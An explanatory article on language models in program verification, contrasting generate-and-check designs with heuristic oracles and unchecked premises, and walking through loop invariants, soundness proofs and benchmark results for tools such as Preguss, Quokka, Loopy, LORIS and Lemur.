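# Generate-and-check and heuristic-oracle uses of language models in program verification

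## What a program verifier proves, and where a language model can enter

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, for example that it never divides by zero or that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. A program verifier is a tool that takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do, then searches for a proof and returns true, false or unknown. Unknown is a common result because no algorithm can settle such questions for all programs, and even on short programs a verifier usually needs hints about why the code works. Specialists have traditionally written these hints by hand.

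Language models now write many of these hints, and the hints are often wrong. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. Some designs stay sound whatever the model produces, but others that look much the same can become unsound, depending on how the rest of the tool uses the model's output. A very small program is enough to show the difference.

### One loop and five candidate invariants

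```
x = 0; y = 0
while x < 10 do
    x = x + 1; y = y + 2
assert y = 20
```

The last line is the specification, which requires y to equal 20 when the loop ends. A reader can confirm this by counting ten rounds that each add 2. Counting no longer works if the 10 is replaced by an input of unknown size, so verifiers rely on a loop invariant. This is a single statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop, however many rounds there are.

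Before it can use a candidate invariant in a proof, the verifier has to establish three conditions, which Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, call initiation, consecution and sufficiency:

1. The candidate holds at the start, here with x = 0 and y = 0.
2. The body preserves it. From any state in which the candidate and the loop condition x < 10 both hold, one run of the body leads to a state in which the candidate holds again.
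3. It is strong enough at exit. The candidate together with x ≥ 10 implies y = 20.

The first two conditions are a proof by induction over the rounds of the loop, and the third connects the result to the specification. (None of them shows that the loop ever ends. That takes a separate argument, in this case that 10 − x shrinks with every round and the loop stops when it reaches zero.)

Each condition becomes a proof obligation, one logical formula that must be valid for the whole proof to hold. For the candidate "y = 2x and x ≤ 10", the obligation for the second condition is

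> y = 2x and x ≤ 10 and x < 10 ⇒ y + 2 = 2(x + 1) and x + 1 ≤ 10

The verifier passes the negation of this formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data. If the solver shows that no integers make the left side true and the right side false, the obligation is valid. Otherwise it may return a counterexample. The table shows which of the three conditions each of five candidates meets, with a counterexample for each condition that fails.

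| Candidate | Holds at the start | Body preserves it | Gives y = 20 at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x and x ≤ 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| y = 2x | yes | yes | no: x = 11, y = 22 |
| x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 20 | yes | no: x = 5, y = 20 leads to y = 22 | no: x = 10, y = 7 |
| y ≤ 15 | yes | no: x = 7, y = 14 leads to y = 16 | no: x = 10, y = 0 |
| false | no | yes | yes |

Only "y = 2x and x ≤ 10" passes the verifier's checks. "y = 2x" is a valid invariant, but it does not rule out the loop stopping at x = 11, so it cannot complete the proof.

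The statement "x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 20" is true in every state the program reaches. But it also allows x = 5 with y = 20, which the program never reaches, and from there the body raises y to 22. The verifier's only information about which states are reachable comes from the invariant, so it has to reject the statement even though it is true. Pirzada and colleagues use the term inductive invariant only for a statement that meets all three conditions. The statement "y ≤ 15" is false, because the eighth round takes y to 16.

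The last candidate is the constant "false", which no state satisfies, so the loop body cannot break it. At exit it implies y = 20, because a contradiction implies anything, including y = 21. It fails only the check at the start. A tool that omitted this check would accept "false" and could then prove any assertion after the loop. *A Tale of 1001 LoC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example to explain why its verification tool, Preguss, deletes any loop invariant that the verifier has not proved.

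### Generate-and-check

Suppose a language model writes the candidates. It could write any of the five, or something that is not a formula at all. If the tool runs all three checks on whatever arrives, the worst result is a wasted attempt. This design is generate-and-check: the model writes something that may be false, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Its correctness argument, for a program P and a claim about P, is

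> For every output o: if Check(P, o) accepts, then the claim about P is true.

The phrase "every output" includes the output of a badly trained model, and of a model misled by a comment planted in the source code. The formula contains no assumption about accuracy, but it requires the check to be rerun in full on each new output.

The method also relies on the mathematical fact that the three conditions together imply the assertion. *LLM2Cert* (2026) separates proving this kind of implication from checking the conditions. A model proposes certificates, which are objects that establish a property of a system if they meet certain conditions. The developers proved once, in the proof assistant Lean, that the conditions imply the property. For each candidate, the tool must then verify every condition, either with an SMT solver or with a proof that Lean's kernel (the small part that checks every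 finished proof) accepts. The candidate and the conditions it must meet stay fixed during this check, so the tool cannot make a failing candidate pass by weakening the conditions.

This approach is older than language models. Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, call it guess-and-check and list earlier sources of guesses: learning from recorded program executions, decision trees, and neural networks trained to predict invariants from program text. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (2024) likewise describes techniques that inferred invariants from test runs, then checked them by static analysis, which works out how a program can behave without running it. In all of these, as Kamath and colleagues put it, soundness "comes solely from proof checking", so a new kind of guesser could replace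 the old ones without a new soundness argument.

Houdini, one of the older algorithms, is still used with language models because it keeps the usable parts of failed guesses. For example, three rejected candidates from the table break into the pieces y = 2x, x ≤ 10, y ≤ 20 and y ≤ 15. Houdini assumes all four, uses the checker to find which ones the loop fails to establish or preserve, drops those and repeats. The first pass drops y ≤ 15, and the second keeps the other three. The loop body did not preserve y ≤ 20 in the table, but it does here because y = 2x excludes states like x = 5, y = 20. Together, the three remaining pieces prove the assertion. The number of calls to the checker grows only linearly with the number of pieces.

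### Heuristic oracles and unchecked premises

A model can also help without writing anything that needs checking, by choosing how the verifier describes the program. Consider a verifier that over-approximates, meaning that it computes a description covering all real behaviours of the program and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose it offers two kinds of description. The faster kind keeps a separate range for each variable, and on the loop above it might end with x between 0 and 10 and y at least 0. That is correct but leaves open whether y is 20, so the verdict is unknown. The slower kind also tracks linear equations between variables, which lets the verifier find y = 2x and return true. If the model picks the wrong kind, the verifier wastes time or fails to prove the property, but it cannot return an incorrect verdict, because both descriptions cover every state the program can reach.

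A model in this position is a heuristic oracle, meaning that it chooses only among options that all keep the result sound. The argument for soundness therefore differs from the one for generate-and-check.

> For every choice c in the allowed set C: the analysis of P under c is sound.

Nothing tests c while the tool runs. The argument relies on a theorem, proved once for all of C, and on an interface that accepts only members of C. Both are worth checking in a real system. A later version of the tool may add an option that the theorem doesn't cover. Or the interface may accept free text instead of a menu selection, so that a model can answer "track linear equations, and take it as known that y = 2x + 4". The second part of that answer is a false assertion about the program.

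This brings in a third possibility, which is easy to overlook. Change the first line of the loop so that x starts at the value of a library function `start()` whose source code the verifier does not have. To get any further it needs a contract for `start`, the specification of one function: what callers must ensure (the precondition) and what the function then guarantees (the postcondition). A model reads the documentation and writes the postcondition "returns 0". The verifier now proves y = 20, and every step it takes is correct. If the function in fact returns 5, the loop runs five times and y ends at 10. The contract is an unchecked premise, something the model supplies that the verdict relies on and that nothing tests. The tool has established only a conditional:

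> For every premise u: if the tool accepts P under u, and u is true, then the claim about P is true.

If the model writes the specification as well as the proof, the checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification describes what anybody wanted. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying language-model reasoning, found this problem even in the most rigorous scheme it covered, where Lean's kernel checks each proof but the model writes the statements to be proved. The survey traced every failure it catalogued to the checker's input. In one case, a checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model whose work it was judging gave it the wrong subproblems.

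Soundness is independent of the language model when no model output can lead to a false verdict. Generate-and-check and heuristic oracles both have this property if the tool implements them correctly. A tool that uses unchecked premises from the model lacks it, even if those premises are right 99 times in 100, because its soundness then depends on the model. Such a tool may still be very useful.

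Even when a verdict does not depend on the model, a person who believes it must trust the checker, the specification, the semantics of the programming language, and the settings. Together these form the verdict's trusted base. Each can be wrong in the loop example with no model involved. The table treats x and y as mathematical integers, but on a machine whose integers run from 0 to 15 and then wrap around, y ends at 4 and the assertion fails. Some verifiers, known as bounded model checkers, explore only a fixed number of steps. If the settings limit the search to seven rounds of the loop, the checker misses the violation of "y ≤ 15" in the eighth. Pirzada and colleagues use a tool that can do bounded searches, but they run it only in a mode that proves invariants for all rounds, so their soundness argument does not depend on where the search stopped.

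### What still depends on the model

A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound, but users also want completeness, the ability to prove every true property of the kind the tool handles. Completeness depends heavily on the model. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) considers a model that tries to prove that a specification accepts a given input-output pair, with the proof assistant Rocq checking the attempt. If the specification rejects the pair, the probability of a valid proof is exactly 0. If it accepts the pair, the probability is some number p between 0 and 1, which depends on the specification, the pair and the model. Better models raise p but do not change the probability of 0 for rejected pairs.

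Experiments with a fixed checker show how much p can vary. Kamath and colleagues collected 469 C programs, each with a single loop over simple numeric variables, and asked GPT-4 for invariants, which the verifier Frama-C then checked. With a bare request, repeated up to 15 times, GPT-4 solved 237 programs. With a longer prompt that explained what an invariant is and gave advice such as stating upper and lower bounds for each variable, it solved 293. Adding Houdini and a repair step raised the total to 398. The soundness argument was the same in all of these runs. Ultimate Automizer, which uses no language model, solved 430, and the two approaches together solved 461.

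Changing the model has a similar effect. In Pirzada and colleagues' experiments, the best configuration, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431 of 499 problems. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B solved 307 by itself and 342 when the tool first gave it the simple facts the verifier had already proved. If the tool runs out of attempts, it reports "unknown".

Speed also depends on the model, because each bad guess requires another call to the checker. Termination, meaning whether the tool itself ever stops, can depend on the model too. A loop of proposals and rejections could go on indefinitely, so designers normally cap it. Wang and colleagues prove that Preguss always terminates, assuming that every query to the model ends or hits a time limit. They allow a fixed number of refinement rounds for each assertion, two in most of their experiments. Neither this theorem nor their soundness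 theorem implies the other.

### Mitchell and Wang's classification

The division into these two designs comes from *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026). Mitchell and Wang call generate-and-check the dominant paradigm and define it much as above. They describe heuristic oracles as models that guide an analysis and "can only make decisions that do not affect soundness". They consider both designs attractive because "the correctness argument is independent of the LLM". Their own work addresses questions for which no checker exists, such as whether a third-party library is safe, where the evidence is in documentation and security advisories. For those questions they propose a framework that records how strong the evidence is for and against each claim. They prove that the framework terminates under stated conditions but do not claim that its conclusions are sound.

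The generate-and-check work they list covers invariants (Quokka and an earlier study by Pei and colleagues), proofs (Baldur and a system for Rust by Chen and colleagues), and candidate specifications (Endres and colleagues, and Richter and Wehrheim). The heuristic-oracle work they list consists of Lemur, Preguss, IRIS, LLMSA, a study by Stechly and colleagues, and a program-refinement system by Cai and colleagues.

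The definitions are clear, but several entries in the second list do not satisfy them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tests GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning, not on programs. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, performance fell in most of the domains, largely because it rejected correct solutions. When an external sound verifier judged them, performance rose, and repeating the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer kept most of the gain. The method with the external verifier is generate-and-check, and these results are a good argument for it. *Automated Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is also generate-and-check, since the model writes code and proof obligations and the tool verifies that the code meets its constraints.

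Two other uses are more troublesome because the model's mistakes reach the result. LLMSA, since renamed NESA, derives its findings by applying logical rules to facts about a program. A parser supplies the syntactic facts, and the model supplies semantic ones, such as which expressions influence the value of which others. The rules use the model's facts as given, so if the model overlooks a dependency, the analysis can miss a bug. Wang, Gao and colleagues report in *NESA* (2024) that the system found 55 of 70 known vulnerabilities in a collection of malicious Android apps, and that 66.27% of its warnings were correct. That beat an industrial tool by a wide margin, but the system still missed 15 vulnerabilities, and a model confined to decisions that do not affect soundness could not cause such misses. In IRIS, the model labels library functions as places where untrusted data enters or does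 harm, and according to *Less Is More* (2026), those labels go straight into the analyser CodeQL.

Mitchell and Wang seem to have noticed some of this. Later in the same paper, they review related work and put IRIS and NESA under a separate heading, LLM-assisted static analysis, and move Preguss to the systems whose output a formal checker consumes. Vocabulary may be part of the trouble, since Pirzada and colleagues call the model in an ordinary guess-and-check tool a "heuristic proposal function". Establishing what a system's verdicts rest on requires tracing where each model output goes, because the system's place on a list does not show this.

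### Preguss, which appears in both groups

Preguss looks for runtime errors in C programs, such as numeric overflows and invalid memory reads. Before any language model is involved, a static analyser adds an assertion to every operation that might fail, stating a condition that would rule the failure out. Because the analyser over-approximates, many of these assertions are false alarms, warning of errors that cannot occur. Preguss then works through the assertions, starting with functions that call no others and moving up to their callers. When the verifier cannot prove an assertion, the model receives the failed proof obligation, the function containing the assertion and, in a second step, that function's callees. The model writes specifications that might help, and the verifier tries again.

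How Preguss handles a wrong specification depends on its kind. It keeps loop invariants and postconditions only if the verifier proves them. In one of the Preguss paper's examples, a function `id` returns its argument unchanged, and a caller divides by `id(1)`. The model proposes three postconditions: the result equals the argument, the result is never zero, and the result is non-zero whenever the argument is. Any one of them would be enough to prove that the divisor is not zero. The second is false because `id(0)` returns 0, so Preguss discards it.

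Preconditions need different treatment because they are requirements on callers, which no verifier can prove from inside the function. Preguss keeps each precondition and adds it as an assertion at every call to the function. If the model proposes too strong a precondition, such as requiring that the argument of `id` is never zero, the result is a false alarm at the call `id(0)`, not a missed error. This half of Preguss resembles a heuristic oracle, because whichever precondition the model picks, the proof obligation moves to the callers rather than disappearing. If the analyzed code contains no caller, the verdict holds only on the assumption that the precondition is met.

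The soundness theorem is conditional in the same way. It states that the program is free of runtime errors under a list of hypotheses, which also includes the assertions that Preguss could not settle and assumed to continue. The result becomes unconditional once a person or another tool has validated every hypothesis, provided the static analyser missed no possible error. Mitchell and Wang cite a shorter workshop version, *Preguss* (2025), which had no such theorem. In it, Wang, Lin and colleagues left the soundness proof to future work and warned that function pointers in C can hide calls from the analysis. Nothing checks the precondition of a hidden call, so the map of which function calls which belongs to the trusted base, along with the analyser and the verifier.

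A more competent model leaves fewer specifications that need human intervention. Wang and colleagues report that, on real programs of more than a thousand lines, Preguss cut the number of these specifications by 80.6% to 88.9%. It also helped them identify six runtime errors, later confirmed as real, in a spacecraft control system of 1,280 lines.

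## Quokka: guessed loop invariants tested by two verifier queries

Quokka, another tool for C programs, asks the model for a single loop invariant and always checks it with two calls to an ordinary verifier, whereas Preguss has a different rule for each kind of specification. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) first published the procedure in *InvBench* as a way to measure how well models write invariants. A revised version, *Quokka*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and also presents it as a tool that outperforms earlier verifiers built on language models.

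### The procedure

The model receives a C program with numbered lines and a list of loop headers, the places where execution reaches the start of a loop. It picks one and writes a condition for it. Call this candidate q, and call the property to prove p. The tool then sends the verifier two queries about the program P and runs them in parallel:

The first query, V(P, ∅, q), checks whether q holds every time execution reaches the chosen place. The second query, V(P, {q}, p), checks whether p holds if the verifier may assume q.

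V stands for the verifier's answer, which is true, false or unknown, and the braces hold the assumptions. To assume q, the tool inserts a statement at the chosen place. The statement does nothing when q is true, and it ends the run, without an error, when q is false. Three rules turn the two answers into a verdict:

1. If V(P, {q}, p) is false, the verdict is false, whatever the first answer was.
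2. If V(P, ∅, q) is true and V(P, {q}, p) is true or unknown, the verdict is the second answer.
3. If V(P, ∅, q) is not true and V(P, {q}, p) is not false, the verdict is unknown.

These rules cover all nine combinations of answers. Only one combination, true for both queries, gives the verdict true.

### Why the verdicts are sound

The proof assumes that the verifier's own answers of true and false are correct. It assumes nothing about q.

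If the verdict is true, both queries returned true. The first result means that q holds whenever a run of P reaches the chosen place, so the inserted assumption never stops a run, and the program with the assumption has the same runs as P. The second result means that p holds in all of these runs, so p holds in P.

If the verdict is false, the second query returned false, so some run of the program with the assumption violates p. Before the violation, this run passed the assumption every time it reached it, and passing the assumption changes no variables. The same steps without the assumption are therefore a run of P that violates p at the same point.

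This second argument works even if q is wrong. Suppose the body of the background loop, which adds 1 to x and 2 to y in each of ten rounds, also asserted that y is never 6. With the false assumption "y ≤ 15", the verifier would still find that y reaches 6 in the third round. That violation is real because it happens before y exceeds 15, when the assumption would end the run.

The verdict unknown makes no claim about p, so it needs no proof.

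The proof relies on the inserted statement changing no variable, and whether that holds depends on what the model wrote. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value, and the assignment counts as true unless the value is zero. Suppose the property to prove is that y is 21 after the background loop, which is false, and the model proposes the C expression `y = 21`. In the first query, the expression sets y to 21 and passes. In the second, it sets y to 21 on the last visit to the loop header, just before the loop ends, so the final assertion holds. The verifier answers both queries correctly, but the resulting verdict is wrong. Wei and colleagues prevent this with a syntactic filter that rejects any expression that changes a variable. The filter is a few lines of code and is part of the trusted base.

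### A false assumption makes the second query succeed

In the background loop, y is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 at the loop header. If q is "y ≤ 15", the first query returns false, because the eighth iteration raises y from 14 to 16.

In the second query, the run completes eight rounds, returns to the loop header with y = 16 and stops at the inserted statement. It never reaches the assertion after the loop, so no run violates the assertion and the verifier correctly returns true. This success is vacuous, and the verifier would also return true if the assertion were y = 21 or y = 1,000. A tool that skipped the first query would therefore accept y = 21 as proved. Here the first answer is false, so the third rule applies and the verdict is unknown.

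The table gives the answers for four candidates, assuming a verifier strong enough to settle every query on such a small program.

| Candidate q | Does q hold? | y = 20, assuming q | Verdict on y = 20 | y = 21, assuming q | Verdict on y = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | true | true | true | false | false |
| x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 20 | true | true | true | false | false |
| y ≤ 15 | false | true | unknown | true | unknown |
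| false | false | true | unknown | true | unknown |

The first two candidates failed the checks in the background section, where "y = 2x" was too weak at the exit and the loop body did not preserve "x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 20". They succeed here because each query is a full verification run, in which the verifier can work out missing facts such as x ≤ 10. The model's candidates therefore only have to be true and helpful, even if they don't complete the proof on their own.

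The column for y = 20 also shows that skipping the first query is harmless when the property is true, since a property that holds on every run still holds when some runs are cut short. But skipping it can make the verifier accept a false property. For the same reason, a first query that times out must count as a failure. If the tool treated "no counterexample found yet" as true, a slow enough check of "y ≤ 15" would let the false proof through.

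### The first experiment

If a verifier can find loop invariants on its own, the reason to ask a language model for them is speed. A good invariant splits one hard query into two easier ones. When Wei and colleagues gave UAutomizer (Ultimate Automizer) the invariants from its own earlier proofs, it ran 1.86 times as fast on average over 100 problems.

The evaluation used 226 C programs from SV-COMP, a software verification competition, to test whether models could provide similar help. UAutomizer had solved half of them within 30 seconds (the easy half) and the other half in 30 to 600 seconds (the hard half). Each of seven models proposed one invariant per program, and the measured time included the time the model took to write it. The table shows five of the seven models.

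| Model | Verified invariants, easy half | Faster than UAutomizer, easy half | Average speed-up over all easy problems | Verified invariants, hard half | Faster than UAutomizer, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.8% | 28.3% | 1.09× | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 26.5% | 1.06× | 11.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.6% | 8.8% | 1.02× | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 5.3% | 1.01× | 11.5% | 0.9% |
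| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.00× | 12.4% | 0% |

An invariant counted as verified only if the check finished within the time UAutomizer had needed for the whole problem, so these percentages understate how many proposals were true. Many true proposals were useless. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the task is to show that x is never 145. "x > 0" is true but doesn't help, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" proves this, because 145 leaves remainder 5. On the hard half, the only dramatic speedup was on one problem, which was solved almost 30 times faster with gpt-oss-120b's invariant.

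Wei and colleagues concluded that verifiers based on language models did not yet offer a significant advantage over UAutomizer. This conclusion was mainly about three earlier tools. Given 600 seconds on the hard half, Lemur (the subject of the next section) solved 73 of 113 problems, Loopy solved 50 and LaM4Inv none, though LaM4Inv may have needed preparation steps that its developers never documented. UAutomizer was certain to solve all 113, because Wei and colleagues had chosen only problems it could solve. Lemur's developers had instead tested it on 47 problems that UAutomizer could not solve in 600 seconds, and Lemur solved 19 of them.

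The results on the other tools' own test sets are better evidence because those problems weren't chosen based on whether UAutomizer could solve them. On Loopy's 469 programs, UAutomizer solved 413 and Loopy 403 within 600 seconds. On LaM4Inv's 316 programs, UAutomizer and LaM4Inv each solved 299, but UAutomizer solved all of its 299 within 10 seconds, while LaM4Inv solved only 144 in that time. Part of the gap comes from the underlying verifier. Loopy uses Frama-C and LaM4Inv uses the bounded model checker ESBMC, and Wei and colleagues consider UAutomizer stronger than either. The SV-COMP programs were also longer, averaging 62 lines in the hard half compared with 22 to 27 in the earlier test sets, and they contained arrays, pointers and multiple loops.

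### The later version

The later version tested nine models on 866 problems from SV-COMP. The models produced between 342 and 710 verified invariants each, and GPT-5.2 produced the most. With a limit of 60 seconds per problem, these invariants let Quokka solve 5 to 21 problems that UAutomizer alone did not, but with a limit of 500 seconds, the gain shrank to one problem or none. So the invariants mostly saved time on problems that UAutomizer would have solved by itself a few minutes later. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with ESBMC as the verifier, where GPT-5.2 added 30 problems at 60 seconds and one at 500 seconds.

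This is consistent with the first version. Quokka clearly beats the older tools based on language models, but it leads UAutomizer only when time is short, and by at most 21 problems out of 866. Quokka solved 353 problems that Lemur did not, 129 of them with more than one loop. Wei and colleagues attribute this to Quokka's simplicity. Quokka uses one candidate at one place, whereas Lemur tries many candidates at many places, one after another, and goes back to the model when a check times out.

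Newer models also generate invariants faster. GPT-5.2 needed about 1.1 seconds per invariant and o3 about 8, which matters when the verifier alone takes less than 30 seconds. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step reduced the number of verified invariants from 710 to 639 and raised the average solving time under the 60-second limit from 22.2 to 33.4 seconds. Showing it two worked examples instead raised the number to 764 and cut the time to 19.4 seconds.

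### Sampling and training

A simple way to get better proposals is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N candidates and the tool checks them all in parallel, keeping the one that leads to the fastest verification. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sped up 8.8% of the easy problems with one candidate and 22.1% with 16, while o3 went from 28.3% to 35.4%. Sampling more candidates usually produces more false ones, but the soundness proof applies to each candidate separately, so the extra guesses add processor time without making the result unsound.

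Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) gave mixed results. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,589 practice programs and took the invariants from UAutomizer's proofs. After training on these, Qwen3-Coder-480B sped up 29.2% of the easy problems, compared with 8% before, but the training did not help on the hard half. The later version reports only a modest gain.

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the training data. UAutomizer's invariants are correct but often unreadable. For one small loop it produced 603 characters with 21 alternatives, when 5x + 3y = 300 would have been enough. Training Qwen3-4B on such output lowered the share of its conditions that were well-formed from 99.2% to 81.3%. Pinto and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite the long invariants, and kept only rewrites that passed both of Quokka's queries.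 After training on these, Qwen3-4B produced verified invariants for 44.4% of 123 hard problems, up from 22.8%.

In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) made training data by deliberately breaking correct invariants, for example by dropping a clause or loosening a bound. They paired each broken version with the verifier's error message and the correct original. They used the verifier built into Dafny, a programming language in which programmers write specifications and invariants alongside the code. After training on this data, the small model Gemma-4-E4B verified 50.8% of 472 Dafny programs at the first attempt, up from 8.1%, and Qwen3.5-4B verified 53.6%, up from 9.3%. Models of this size run on an ordinary computer, so users don't need to send their code to another company.

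### How often models get it right, and whether they can repair mistakes

Reported success rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, gave GPT-4o up to 50 attempts at each of 210 problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed all three invariant conditions. GPT-4o solved 49% with written instructions and 76% when given two solved examples of similar problems instead. Combining the two gave 78%, but that figure leaves out the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model. Earlier researchers had already found valid invariants for the set these problems came from, so the problems were probably easier than average.

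When Akhond and colleagues asked GPT-4o to meet each condition separately, it met the condition at the start of the loop for 45% of problems, the condition at the exit for 40%, and the condition that the loop body preserves the invariant for only 15%. Preservation is harder because the candidate must still hold after one iteration from every state it allows, including states the program never reaches.

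GPT-4o was poor at repairing its wrong invariants. It fixed 6% of them when told which condition had failed, and 16% when also given specific values that broke the condition.

The older tool Loopy avoids much of the need for repair by salvaging the usable parts of wrong guesses. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) is an early report on the 469-program experiment from the background section. Loopy first checks each of the model's answers as a whole. If none succeeds, it pools the individual invariants from all the answers and uses Houdini to prune them to an inductive set. With GPT-4, pruning raised the number of solved programs from 293 to 383, and repair then raised it to 398. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 370 with pruning. Evidently the models often wrote the invariants a proof needed, but not all in one answer.

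Pruning doesn't weaken the soundness argument. If the checker attributes a failure to the wrong invariant, Houdini may discard one it needed and miss a proof, but any set it returns as a success has passed the full check. Loopy failed on 71 programs. Kamath and colleagues found that 44 of these needed an invariant of the form "either this or that", for instance because the loop behaves differently in its first and second halves. In another 10, Loopy had found correct invariants but Frama-C failed to confirm them. King and Koutavas note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its programming interface in 2026, so nobody can repeat the GPT-4 experiments now.

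More recent work suggests that repair depends heavily on the feedback. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a counter j runs from 1 to m. The model's invariants were true but omitted the upper bound j ≤ m + 1. When the model was told only that its invariants were insufficient, it proposed the final assertion as an invariant, but the loop body does not preserve it.

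Their tool, LORIS, instead asks the model to write a step-by-step proof of the failed condition. A separate session of the model translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver tests it. In the example, the solver rejected the step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1". When LORIS reported that specific mistake, the model added the missing bound and verification succeeded.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 single-loop programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Feedback was necessary in 41.2% of the successful runs with GPT-4.1 and in 65.9% with o4-mini. LORIS's success rates are much higher than Akhond and colleagues' 16%, but LORIS can go through many rounds of feedback, and most of the models it used are newer.

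The translation step in LORIS is also often wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand, and only 90 matched what the model had written. A wrong translation can lead the model to fix an error it never made, but it cannot produce a false verdict, because Frama-C still checks every final invariant against the original program. Most of LORIS's failures had one of two causes. In some programs, the model misunderstood the program as a whole, for example by missing that one branch of the loop could never run. In others, the loop body did not preserve an invariant, and the model weakened or deleted the invariant when it should have strengthened it.

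### What a bad model costs

If the model always proposed "y ≤ 15", or "false", Quokka would keep returning "unknown". Pinto and colleagues therefore recommend running the original query, without any invariant, in parallel with the other two and taking the first conclusive answer. A bad guess then uses extra processors but hardly delays the result. On their 123 hard problems, they calculate that this arrangement with GPT-5.2 would reduce the average time from 193 seconds to 163, including the time the model takes to generate its output. GPT-5.2's invariants were correct in 72.4% of cases but made verification faster in only 37.1%.

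For the three best models in the later Quokka experiments, most failures involved at least one query that timed out. The verifier refuted the proposed invariant in only the remaining 10% to 18%. In one of the timeouts, the invariant stated only that two counters are always equal. Both counters start at zero and go up by one in every round, but the program also computed fifth powers.

Some problems therefore remain unsolved even with a good model. UAutomizer had timed out on 20 of Pinto and colleagues' hard problems. GPT-5.2's invariants were enough to solve two or three of these in each run, and the rest stayed "unknown".

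## Lemur: a model that proposes subgoals inside a proof calculus

Quokka discards a candidate invariant that the verifier cannot prove, even if a second invariant would have made the first easy to prove. Lemur, an older tool, turns the unproved candidate into a new goal and asks the model for help proving it, so a finished proof can be a chain of several invariants. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) present the method in *LEMUR* as a calculus, a fixed list of rules for moving from one state of a proof attempt to the next. They proved that following these rules never produces a false verdict, whatever the model proposes. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

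### The eight rules

Wu and colleagues call the state of a proof attempt a configuration. A configuration is either a final result (Success or Fail) or a combination of the program, at most one assumption, and a trail. No rule changes the program. An assumption is a property that the model has proposed and the verifier has not proved. The trail is a list of goals that begins with the original property and ends with the current goal. Each property consists of a condition and the program line where it should hold. The attempt starts with no assumption and only the original property in the trail.

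Each rule requires a particular answer from the verifier. As in Quokka's second query, "assuming q" means that a run stops at q's line if q is false there.

| Rule | Answer required from the verifier | Supplied by the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | unknown for the current goal | a property q | q becomes the assumption |
| Repair 1 | unknown for the current goal, assuming q | a replacement for q | the replacement becomes the assumption |
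| Decide | true for the current goal, assuming q | nothing | q becomes the current goal, with no assumption |
| Repair 2 | false for the current goal q, with no assumption | a replacement for q | Lemur returns to the previous goal and assumes the replacement |
| Backtrack | false or unknown for the current goal q | a fresh property | Lemur returns to the previous goal and assumes the fresh property |
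| Success 1 | true for the current goal, with no assumption | nothing | Success |
| Success 2 | true for the previous goal, assuming the current goal q is false; q must also be stable | nothing | Success |
| Fail | false for the original property, when it is the only goal | nothing | Fail |

Four rules use the model, and each makes the model's output the assumption. Only Decide can move a property from the assumption into the trail, and only after the verifier has proved that the current goal follows from that property. Both Success rules require an empty assumption, so Lemur cannot report success while it still relies on an unproved property.

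Repair 1 prompts the model to strengthen a property that was too weak to complete the proof, and Repair 2 prompts it to correct one that the verifier refuted. Backtrack prompts it for a new property, which also helps when the verifier timed out on q. Several rules can apply at once, and the soundness proof holds whichever one is chosen. Fail depends only on the original property, because a false subgoal does not make the original property false.

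Success 2 uses a subgoal that is not an invariant. Suppose a program reads a number n before its loop and never changes it, and the model proposes "n > 0". Some inputs make this false, but within a single run n is either always positive or never positive, so the verifier can prove the previous goal separately for each case. Wu and colleagues call a property stable if, in each run, it is true at every visit to its line or false at every visit.

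Without the stability condition, this rule could prove false properties. In the background loop, y increases from 0 to 20, so the assertion that y is 21 at the end is false. If the verifier assumes "y ≤ 15", the run stops before the assertion. If it assumes "y > 15", the run stops at the first visit to the loop header, where y is 0. The verifier correctly returns true both times, but neither result covers the real run, in which "y ≤ 15" is true at first and false later. An implementation therefore needs a reliable test for stability, and that test becomes part of the trusted base along with the verifier. One safe test accepts only lines that a run visits at most once.

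### Why no proposal can produce a false verdict

According to the soundness theorem, the original property holds in every run if Lemur reaches Success, and some run violates it if Lemur reaches Fail. As with Quokka, the theorem assumes that the verifier is correct whenever it answers true or false.

The proof for Success shows that every goal in the trail implies the original property throughout the attempt. This is trivial at the start, when the original property is the only goal. Decide is the only rule that lengthens the trail, and it adds a goal q only when the verifier has shown that q implies the goal before it. That goal implies the original property, so q does too. The other rules shorten the trail or leave it unchanged. When the verifier proves the last goal without any assumption, the original property follows.

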